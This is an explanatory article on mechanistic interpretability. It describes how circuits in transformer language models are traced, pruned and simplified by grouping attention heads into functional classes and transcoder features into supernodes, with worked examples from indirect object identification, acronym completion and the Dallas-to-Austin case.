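# Grouping the parts of large neural network circuits into modules, supernodes and higher-level variables

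## What is a circuit, and why is it hard to read?

A language model predicts the next word of a text through billions of small arithmetic steps. Training sets the numbers used in those steps, so nobody knows in advance which steps produce a given behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the model's internals. Their central object is the circuit, a subgraph of the model's computation that accounts for a chosen behaviour, such as completing an acronym or making a verb agree with its subject. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the nodes of this subgraph to be individual units of computation and the edges to be the causal influence of one unit on another.

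Software can now extract such subgraphs for many behaviours, but they are hard to read. *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's methods paper (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, March 2025), reports that a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges even after everything with little effect is removed. An explanation that a person can hold in mind has perhaps ten parts. Reducing a graph to that size means merging its parts into larger units, and whether a merger makes sense depends on what the parts are and how they interact.

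### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds two further vectors at every token position, one from an attention block and one from a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The running total is the residual stream. Written out, the stream after layer i is

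r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i),

where a(i) is the attention output and m(i) the MLP output. The stream does no processing of its own. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: a layer "reads" from the stream through a linear map and "writes" its result back by addition, so any later layer can pick up what an earlier one has left there. After the last layer, one more linear map converts the stream into logits, a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher the score, the more probable the token.

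An attention block consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and copy information from one token's position to another's. Each head does two separable computations. The first produces the attention pattern, the weights that set how much each position takes from itself and from each earlier position. The second determines what the head copies and in what form. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects this split to the practice of classifying heads by role, for instance as "previous token heads".

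An MLP layer processes each position separately and usually has several thousand neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values in the residual stream, using fixed input weights, and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream.

### Features and neurons

Neurons look like the obvious nodes for a circuit. Many of them, though, are polysemantic, which means that one neuron fires on several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the standard remedy, a sparse dictionary. This is an auxiliary network that takes in some of the model's activations, h, and computes

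z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), then h′ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The vector z is much longer than h, often 32 times or more, and training pushes nearly all of z's entries to zero on any one input. Each entry of z is a feature. A researcher looks at the texts on which the feature fires most strongly and the tokens it makes more probable, then gives it a label such as "ends of plural noun subjects".

If h′ has to reproduce h, the dictionary is a sparse autoencoder. A transcoder imitates an MLP layer's computation by reproducing the layer's output from its input, while a sparse autoencoder only redescribes activations. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

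Two 2026 papers have weakened the case against using neurons as the units of a circuit. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B and reproduced almost all of its preference for the right verb form with about 200 MLP neurons, a circuit as small as those built from autoencoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open transcoders and found that in late layers, roughly half of all feature activations came from features whose input and output weights closely match those of a single neuron. Transcoders kept an advantage on very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers looked for a transcoder feature and a neuron that detect it. The chosen feature's strongest example contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, and the chosen neuron's almost never did. Both kinds of unit therefore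 remain in use, but the choice makes little difference to someone reading a circuit, since 200 neurons are no easier to understand than 200 features.

### Ablation, patching and steering

One way to test whether a unit does what its label suggests is to ablate it, which means setting its activation to zero or to its average over a dataset, and check whether the output changes. Ablation can also test a whole circuit. Arora and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the behaviour remains when they ablate everything outside it, and complete if the behaviour disappears when they ablate the circuit itself.

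*MURANO* (2026) defines activation patching as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the corresponding place in a run on another input, and measuring how the output changes. For example, if a patch from "The parent" into "The parents" changes the predicted "are" to "is", the patched part carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

Steering scales a unit's activation up or down, or adds a chosen direction to the model's state. Setting a feature to zero may barely change the output, so Ameisen and colleagues commonly multiply it by −1 and often need still larger factors.

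### Building an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model. The largest CLT for the small model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When these features replaced all the MLPs, the most probable next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts, which excluded easy tokens.

That fit is too loose to explain any single answer, so they correct the error separately for each prompt. They add the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction back in as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the real run. The rebuilt model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's threshold, so the direct effect of one feature on the input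 of another is linear.

An attribution graph records those effects. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s on the prompt and w(s→t) is a fixed linear weight. The weight adds up all routes from the output vectors of s to the input weights of t, through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A source with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2 to the target, and all the edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Since the routes pass through attention patterns, w holds for this prompt only.

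Besides active features, the graph has nodes for the input tokens, the most likely output tokens, and errors. An error node represents what the transcoder failed to reproduce at one layer and position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches it stops there.

The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The main paths in the graph run from features for the last three words of the name, through features that promote their initials, to the output. Graphs for other prompts explain less. When a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph has edges straight from the earlier "Sally" to the predicted "Sally". It doesn't explain the interesting step, which is how the attention pattern picked out the earlier position, because that pattern is frozen.

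Matching the output on one prompt also does not prove that the rebuilt model uses the same mechanism as the original. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by ablating features one at a time on 20 prompts. They found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the measured effect. That is good enough to generate hypotheses, which then need to be tested with their own interventions. Researchers from five organisations later replicated the method in a joint publication introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. In it, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen point out that each graph traces a single run, so it can show how a model computes 57 + 39 but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

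### Pruning, and how much it leaves

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges before pruning. Longer texts produce larger graphs, because each token adds its own active features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) avoids this growth by averaging activations over whole turns of a conversation. Its graph for one 14-turn conversation still had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges, though it covered only four layers of the model. Pruning reduced it to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges.

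The pruning algorithm, which Der and colleagues took over from Ameisen and colleagues, ranks nodes by their influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Call the resulting matrix M. Its square holds the strength of all two-step paths, its cube that of all three-step paths, and the sum

B = M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

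covers paths of every length. Reading off the entries of B that end at the output tokens, weighted by the probability of each token, gives every node one influence score. The algorithm keeps the top-ranked nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, and then, by a similar ranking, the edges that account for 98% of what is left. Both thresholds are arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say themselves; they chose them by hand to get graphs of a manageable size.

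Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph still covers. The graph completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from kept features or tokens, rather than from errors and dropped nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. (It is unrelated to the test of the same name for ablated circuits.) The stricter graph replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the input tokens through kept features. In a chain of three steps where every node draws 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from errors, completeness is 0.8, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, about 0.51, of the influence traces back to the input. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", a CLT graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while a graph from transcoders that each cover a single layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Single-layer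 graphs tend to have longer paths, and error can enter at each extra step.

Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", at four thresholds:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Graph completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The first cut removes 99 nodes and lowers the score by 0.04. The last removes only 28 nodes and lowers it by 0.12, roughly ten times as much per node. Even for a two-letter completion of a one-line prompt, the remaining 27-node graph is only nearly small enough to read, and more than 40% of the influence-weighted input to its nodes is unexplained.

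### Dropping nodes and merging them

Pruning shrinks a graph by removing parts of it, and whatever it removes counts as error. Coarse-graining instead replaces each group of nodes with a single unit that pools its members' contributions. This keeps the contributions in the graph but loses the differences between members. A person or an algorithm also has to decide which nodes belong together.

Merging is attractive because many nodes in a graph are near-duplicates. One cause is feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries tend to break one concept into several narrower features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, as a general "say 'during'" feature would be. But each feature fired on only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the CLT grew. A single prompt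 can activate several of these narrow features, which then all appear in its graph with much the same role. A smaller dictionary would split concepts less but also capture less of the computation.

Repetition across layers also creates duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed this path into features of the first layer.

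Splitting also makes pruning less reliable because the algorithm ranks nodes individually. For example, a concept might account for 20% of the influence on an output. A single feature representing it would rank near the top and survive, but if twenty narrow features share that influence equally, each accounts for only 1%, and a strict threshold may drop them all. Merging the twenty features before pruning would keep the concept.

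Researchers have grouped the parts of circuits by different criteria. Some sorted attention heads by their jobs in a circuit. Users of attribution graphs gather features with the same role on a prompt into supernodes, and others combine the graphs of many prompts and count only units that recur. One can also ignore meaning at first and group parts by connectivity, looking for modules whose members interact more with each other than with the rest of the network. Researchers who use causal abstraction start with a proposed algorithm and match states of the network to the algorithm's high-level variables, such as "the state that contains the city".

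## How were attention heads sorted into functional classes by hand?

The standard example of sorting heads by hand is a study of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 sentences built from templates, GPT-2 small rated the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time. The indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's by 3.56 on average, and this logit difference was the main measure of performance in the experiments.

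Three steps solve the task: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does something close to this with 26 of its 144 heads, which they sorted into seven classes. (The conference abstract of *Interpretability in the Wild* counts 28 heads.)

| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", copy in information about the word before it, "John" |
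| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and supply much the same signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
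| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" to the output if someone ablates the name movers |

### How a head got its label

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that isolates one connection at a time. To test whether a head h directly influences a later part R, they ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then reran the original sentence with h's output taken from the second version and all other heads frozen, and recorded the input that R would receive. Finally, they ran the original sentence again, gave R that input, and let everything after R run normally. A large fall in the logit difference means that the connection from h to R carries information the task needs.

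With the output logits as R, patching heads 9.6 (head 6 in layer 9), 9.9 and 10.0 caused a large fall, while patching 10.7 and 11.10 caused a large rise. The attention patterns of the three helpful heads suggested what they do. From the final "to", they put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit.

To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed a copy score. They took the residual stream at a name's position, passed it through the head's output weights as if the head attended only there, and checked whether the name was among the five highest logits. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for each of the three heads, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these heads name movers. For the two harmful heads, they reversed the sign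 of the weights and got a score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head, so they called them negative name movers.

The next step was to find out why the name movers attend more to "Mary" than to "John". A head compares a query vector, computed at its own position, with a key vector at each earlier position, and gives more attention to better matches. Path patching into the name movers' queries identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching all four made the name movers attend more to the first "John", so the four are called S-inhibition heads, with S for subject.

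These heads could be passing on which name repeats, or where it first stood. Wang and colleagues separated the two by feeding in S-inhibition outputs from sentences with different names or a different order. The results fit a simple sum, with a mean error of 7% of the baseline:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × S_pos + 0.99 × S_tok.

S_pos is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted. S_tok is 1 for the correct name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 if the two names are swapped. The position signal matters more than twice as much as the identity of the name.

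Wang and colleagues traced the position signal back one more step, to heads at the second "John", and sorted these into two groups by their attention patterns. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads attend to the word after it. Induction heads were already known to predict B in text of the form A B … A, with the help of previous-token heads, which store information about A at B's position. The team confirmed these attention patterns for several heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. But in the IOI circuit, the induction heads' output marks where the repeated name first appeared, so the label from the random-token test describes only part of what they contribute.

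The evidence is weaker for borderline members of these classes. Head 0.10, a "fuzzy" duplicate token head, did not show the expected pattern on random tokens. Head 5.8, a "fuzzy" induction head, puts less than 0.1 of its attention on the word it is supposed to attend to. Wang and colleagues say they skipped some checks on both classes for lack of time.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

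Wang and colleagues ran three tests on the finished circuit. To test faithfulness, they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation on the three-name sentences. The remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, 3.10 out of 3.56. The researchers left the MLPs intact throughout, and these also contribute to the task, because without any MLP after the first layer the model assigns the wrong name a higher logit.

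A high faithfulness score is weak evidence for the classes. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit. Leaving out heads that work against the answer raises the score, which can offset the loss from leaving out heads that help.

The completeness test is harder to pass. It removes the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model, and the two should still perform alike. The circuit and model did perform alike when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes. But when they searched for the sets that made the two differ most, the gap reached 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. One of these sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Such mixtures made it hard to tell what the circuit lacks, even with the class labels.

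Minimality requires every head to make a difference in at least one situation. For example, removing all the S-inhibition heads lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0.24. Restoring only head 8.10 raises it to 1.01, and restoring only head 7.3 raises it to 0.43. Every head passed, but the threshold was low enough to include the two weakest backup heads, which each changed the result by 0.04, about 1% of the original logit difference.

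The circuit also led to a successful prediction. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence ("Mary had a good day") should confuse it. With that sentence added, GPT-2 small preferred the subject in 23% of cases, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of the subject had no such effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

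### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They formed the backup class from eight of the heads that had the largest direct effect on the output after the ablation. Each of the eight had an effect above 2%, a cut-off the researchers call arbitrary, and belonged to no other class.

These eight heads behave differently in the intact model but similarly after the name movers are ablated. In the intact model, four resemble name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second. A researcher who never ablated the name movers would have had no reason to group these heads, and a different ablation might have produced a different group.

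This makes it harder to merge the circuit's parts. Combining the three name movers and the eight backups into a single "name copying" unit would correctly predict that the model survives the loss of the name movers, but it would hide the fact that the name movers do most of the copying in an ordinary run.

### Negative heads as copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions, which would limit the loss from confident mistakes. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and described its function more generally. When earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for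 "war". In IOI sentences, the word that other heads are copying is the correct name, so head 10.7 lowers that name's logit.

Part of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten that the head suppresses most. For 95.72%, predicting a token makes the head attend to it more than to any other. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's whole direct effect. By that measure, copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. They don't explain exactly when the head becomes active or how strongly.

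Copy suppression also accounts for some of the compensation that Wang and colleagues had seen. When the name movers are removed, nothing copies "Mary" strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress and the logit difference recovers. The two negative heads account for 39% of the total compensation. Backup heads instead attend more to a name when the name movers stop copying it, and raise its logit.

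The original class was therefore real, but its label was too narrow. The correct next word in every IOI sentence is a name, so a head that suppresses copied words in general appeared to suppress only names. A researcher who labels a group from a single dataset can easily make the same mistake.

### The same classes in other tasks and models

If the classes were specific to IOI sentences, every new behaviour would need its own set. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the IOI classes again in the larger GPT-2 medium, then traced the circuit for a task called Colored Objects. In this task, a text lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

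The two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%, though Merullo and colleagues say they have no exact way to quantify overlap. In the colour task, duplicate token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, "content gatherer" heads pass on which object the question is about, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The content gatherer heads take the place of the other circuit's S-inhibition heads. When the researchers blocked the content gatherer heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about what random guessing among three colours would give.

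GPT-2 medium initially got only 49.6% of these questions right. The inhibition heads were active, but they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced three inhibition heads and one negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit. The researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so the experiment is not evidence that the model could make this correction itself. But it shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works in a task quite different from the one in which Wang and colleagues found it.

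The negative movers were less consistent. In GPT-2 small, they lower the logit of the correct name. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 lowers the logit of the subject, which helps, and it was the most important head for the logit difference. On Colored Objects, it mostly attends to the first token and has little effect. The label describes how a head writes to the output, but the effect on the answer depends on where the head attends.

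Reuse also has limits. Merullo and colleagues traced a third circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of its 18 components, only three appear in the IOI circuit and four in the Colored Objects circuit. Other researchers found that rewording IOI prompts adds edges to the circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) concludes that reuse can occur, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its failure in a new setting.

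A class can also describe heads in several trained models, even when the head numbers differ between them. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random seeds. All six copies learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text, each with different heads. In one copy, ablating the four heads responsible cut accuracy from about 0.96 to about 0.20, while ablating four random heads in the same layer did not change it.

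Xu assigned classes with a fixed rule instead of by hand. For example, a head counts as an induction head if it gives the relevant position at least 30 times the attention that position would get if attention were spread evenly, and more than it gives to any other class's target. The rule is quick and repeatable, but in Pythia 410M and the billion-parameter models it puts at least 70% of heads in the "first token" class, because many heads send most of their attention to the first token regardless of content. Some heads in Pythia 1B probably belong to both the first-token and induction classes, so for a particular task Xu dropped the one-class-per-head rule and collected every head above the threshold.

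### Several functions in one head

Every class described so far is made up of whole heads. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the heads of GPT-2 small into smaller parts using singular value decomposition, which rewrites a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each acting along its own direction at right angles to the others. They then trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's output. On IOI sentences, about 9% of the directions matched the full model's prediction 77% of the time, and accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.70. The method did worse on completing a year, where 5% of the directions matched the full model 33% of the time.

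Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 9.6, a name mover. One of its directions separates names from action words, averaging +3.52 for words like "Mary" and −4.44 for words like "gave". Another responds strongly to names and weakly to words like "the", and tends to be stronger at a name's first mention than at later ones. A third responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to any other. The same first-token direction appears in head 10.0, another name mover.

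The two directions that respond to names match the old label, since a head that moves names has to find them, but detecting the start of a text is a different function. Ahmad and colleagues have not established what each direction causes, so it is unclear how much these directions matter. The decomposition also yields separate directions for any matrix, whether or not the head has separate functions. Still, a single head may be too coarse a unit for describing everything its weights do, even when a class of heads is a good unit for explaining how the model finds "Mary".

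### Published classes as an answer key

By 2026 researchers were using AI agents to do this sorting, and the classes people had already published looked like a natural way to grade them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this with six circuits, including IOI in two models and Colored Objects. Their agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, received 20 prompts and a list of the circuit's components. For each component it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and wrote a description. Claude then grouped the components by their descriptions. A second model, GPT-5, matched each description to a published one, and an algorithm compared the groups. The answer key for IOI in GPT-2 small had 18 heads in six classes and excluded the eight backup heads.

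The agent came fairly close to the published answers but did not consistently match them. It did no better than a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of experimental results and answered once. But Haklay and colleagues found problems with the grading.

Some published labels were doubtful, so an agent graded against them would lose marks for describing those heads correctly. In 2024 Tigges and colleagues called head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. In LLaMA-7B, a published class of 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to retrieve the object in a given box, included several that did not do so consistently.

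Claude also knew some of the answers already. When asked about the IOI circuit without any experimental results, it listed the classes and the numbers of most of their heads. To see how far it relied on memory, the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the results it was given. Its accuracy dropped clearly once noise made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain its performance, but the test doesn't show how much memory helped when the results were cleaner.

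Haklay and colleagues then tested the groupings in a way that doesn't require knowing the correct one. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used the size of that change as the distance between two heads, and scored each grouping by whether heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means a head is no closer to its own group than to another.

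| Circuit | Random groups | Published classes | Agent's best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Colored Objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking (objects in boxes) | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

The published classes always scored higher than random groups, so the experts had found real structure in the models. But the scores are low, and in three of the five circuits the agent's best run produced a tighter grouping than the experts had. A class with a low score may still be correct, because two heads in different layers can do the same job on differently encoded inputs, and swapping their weights would then disrupt the output.

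## How are features grouped into supernodes by hand?

A supernode is a group of nodes in an attribution graph that a researcher treats as one unit with one label. The grouping has to hold for only one prompt, whereas the classes of heads in the IOI circuit had to hold for every sentence of a task. Ameisen and colleagues made these groups by hand for their case studies and drew each group as a box, with arrows for the effects between boxes.

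### What the members share

In the graph for the acronym "DAG", from the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", three features are active on the word "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Those differences might matter on other texts, but only the word's first letter matters for writing the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore merged them into one "Digital" supernode.

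Ameisen and colleagues made similar groups for "Analytics" and "Group". These feed groups that promote a letter in a particular place, such as "say D_" and "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. The groups "say DA_" and "say DAG" come further on. Other features represent that an acronym is in progress and that it already begins with N. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns, which are held fixed in the graph.

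Researchers may group features that are active in similar contexts, have similar links to the input or output tokens, or have similar edges in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues do not rank these criteria, but use whichever similarity matters for the claim they want to make about the mechanism. In early layers, many features respond to one word or a few related words, so it is natural to group them by context. In late layers, many features promote particular tokens, so it is better to group them by those tokens. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and a researcher often has to look at their neighbours in the graph to work out what they do.

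Grouping features only by the facet relevant to the prompt can produce very mixed supernodes. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues built a Michael Jordan supernode that includes features sensitive to "Michael", an early feature for the full name and features for other celebrities. It also includes polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Grouping features by their general meaning would leave that one out, but on this prompt only the name could have activated it.

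Ameisen and colleagues also want the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes with the same sign. Both preferences make sense if the members are partial copies of one thing. A concept that the model keeps amplifying from layer to layer will appear as a chain of features that excite each other. If one member raised the output while another lowered it, a single arrow from the group could not represent both effects.

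These criteria can conflict. In the single-layer transcoder graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other through later layers. Grouping features that promote each other would put all of them in one supernode, but that would hide the step from city to country that completes the analogy. Using two supernodes preserves the step but creates arrows in both directions between them. The original graph has no such loops, because every edge runs from an earlier layer to a later one.

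### The edge between two supernodes

Once the groups exist, their arrows need weights. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a source group S to a target group T as

E(S→T) = Σ_t [ f(t) × Σ_s A′(t,s) ] / Σ_t f(t),

where s runs over the members of S and t over the members of T. A′(t,s) is most naturally the share of t's total input that comes from s, as in the matrix used for pruning. The weight f(t), which they call frac_external, would then be the share of t's input that comes from outside its own supernode. On this reading, the formula first adds up what each target gets from the whole source group. It then averages over the targets, giving less weight to any target that gets most of its input from fellow members.

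Suppose the "Digital" group has two features, s1 and s2, and the "say D_" group has two features, t1 and t2. All the edges are positive, and each row below adds up to 1.

| Target | Share from s1 | Share from s2 | Share from the other target | Share from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| t2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The first target gets 0.5 of its input from "Digital" and nothing from its own group, so f(t1) = 1. The second gets 0.2 from "Digital" and 0.6 from t1, so f(t2) = 0.4. The edge is

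(1 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.4) = 0.58 / 1.4 ≈ 0.41.

A plain average of 0.5 and 0.2 would give 0.35. That understates the role of "Digital", because t2 depends mostly on t1, which gets half its input from "Digital". If we count this indirect input, "Digital" accounts for 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the input to t2 as well. The weighting moves the result part of the way from 0.35 to 0.5.

The formula also handles feature splitting well. If the transcoder had split s1 into two features with shares of 0.15 each, the sum over sources would be the same and the edge would still be 0.41. Averaging over the targets keeps a group from looking strongly connected just because it has many members.

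The merged edge loses the difference between the targets, because 0.41 is not the share for either t1 or t2. Mixed signs would be a bigger problem. If s1 raised a target and s2 lowered it by the same amount, the signed shares would sum to zero, as if the groups were unconnected. Summing absolute values would instead show a strong connection, even though the group has no net effect. This is a practical reason to group features that act in the same direction.

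### Steering a whole supernode

A supernode diagram, like the graph it simplifies, is a hypothesis about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it by changing all the activations in a group together and measuring the other groups and the output. In the acronym experiments, they usually multiplied each activation by −1 and reported the total activation of every other group as a fraction of its original value.

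Suppressing the group for a word weakened the group for its initial. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also reduced the activation of the "say DA_" group, as it should if that group combines the two letters. The Michael Jordan graph has two parallel paths, one from the name and one from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" or the "sport" group had a large effect on the logit of "basketball" but a smaller one on the other group.

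Each cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so steering several together by adding every feature's change at every layer could count the same effect twice, once directly and once through the layers in between. To avoid this, Ameisen and colleagues choose a range of layers, compute the changed MLP outputs for that range once, and hold them fixed. After that range, the model runs normally, except that the attention patterns keep their original values.

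The measured effect depends on the range of layers chosen. The "Analytics" supernode works mostly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG", which are in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those layers, their MLP outputs can't respond to the change, and the measured effect shrinks. For each supernode in the acronym experiment, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that gave the largest fall in the logit, so the size of an effect is less informative than its direction.

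Supernodes also need different steering strengths. Multiplying feature activations by −1 had a clear effect for some supernodes but only a minor effect on the output for "say _A" and "say DA_". One reason is that "say _A" has only one feature, while "say D_" has six. If every feature contributed one unit to the output, reversing all six would lower it by 12 units and reversing one would lower it by 2. The single feature would need a factor of −11 to match the larger drop. Real features don't contribute equally, and "say _A" also acts indirectly, through "say DA_". Ameisen and colleagues saw an effect from "say _A" with a factor of −5.

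It is hard to compare the importance of two groups when the interventions on them use different strengths. A group whose activations must be multiplied by −5 to have an effect may be unimportant, or it may be part of a larger group whose other features the researcher overlooked or the transcoder didn't capture. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their interventions often capture only part of a mechanism, which would explain why setting features to zero is frequently not enough.

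Some of the confirmations are nearly automatic. The steering experiment freezes the same attention patterns as the graph, so if "Digital" has a direct edge to "say D_", suppressing "Digital" will almost inevitably weaken "say D_". The more meaningful test is whether the effect also reaches "say DAG" and the output, as the graph predicts.

Even a successful test is only weak evidence that the right features are in the group. A supernode in which one feature produces the whole effect and two contribute nothing would respond to joint steering just like a supernode with three equal members. Steering the members separately can distinguish these cases. Ameisen and colleagues steered each "Analytics" feature separately to find the layers where it has the most effect, but they describe their validation overall as very coarse. It mostly checks whether a whole group changes other groups and the output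 in the expected direction.

### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known supernode graph is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion to *Circuit Tracing*. It shows how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first find the state and then its capital, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

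To find out, the researchers read the texts on which each feature fires and sorted the features into supernodes. One path in the resulting graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps on this prompt but also uses a shortcut in parallel.

The researchers fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of any intervention. This matters because a researcher who regroups features after seeing the results could make almost any diagram fit. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals instead. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "Texas". Suppressing "say a capital" stopped the model from answering with a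 capital.

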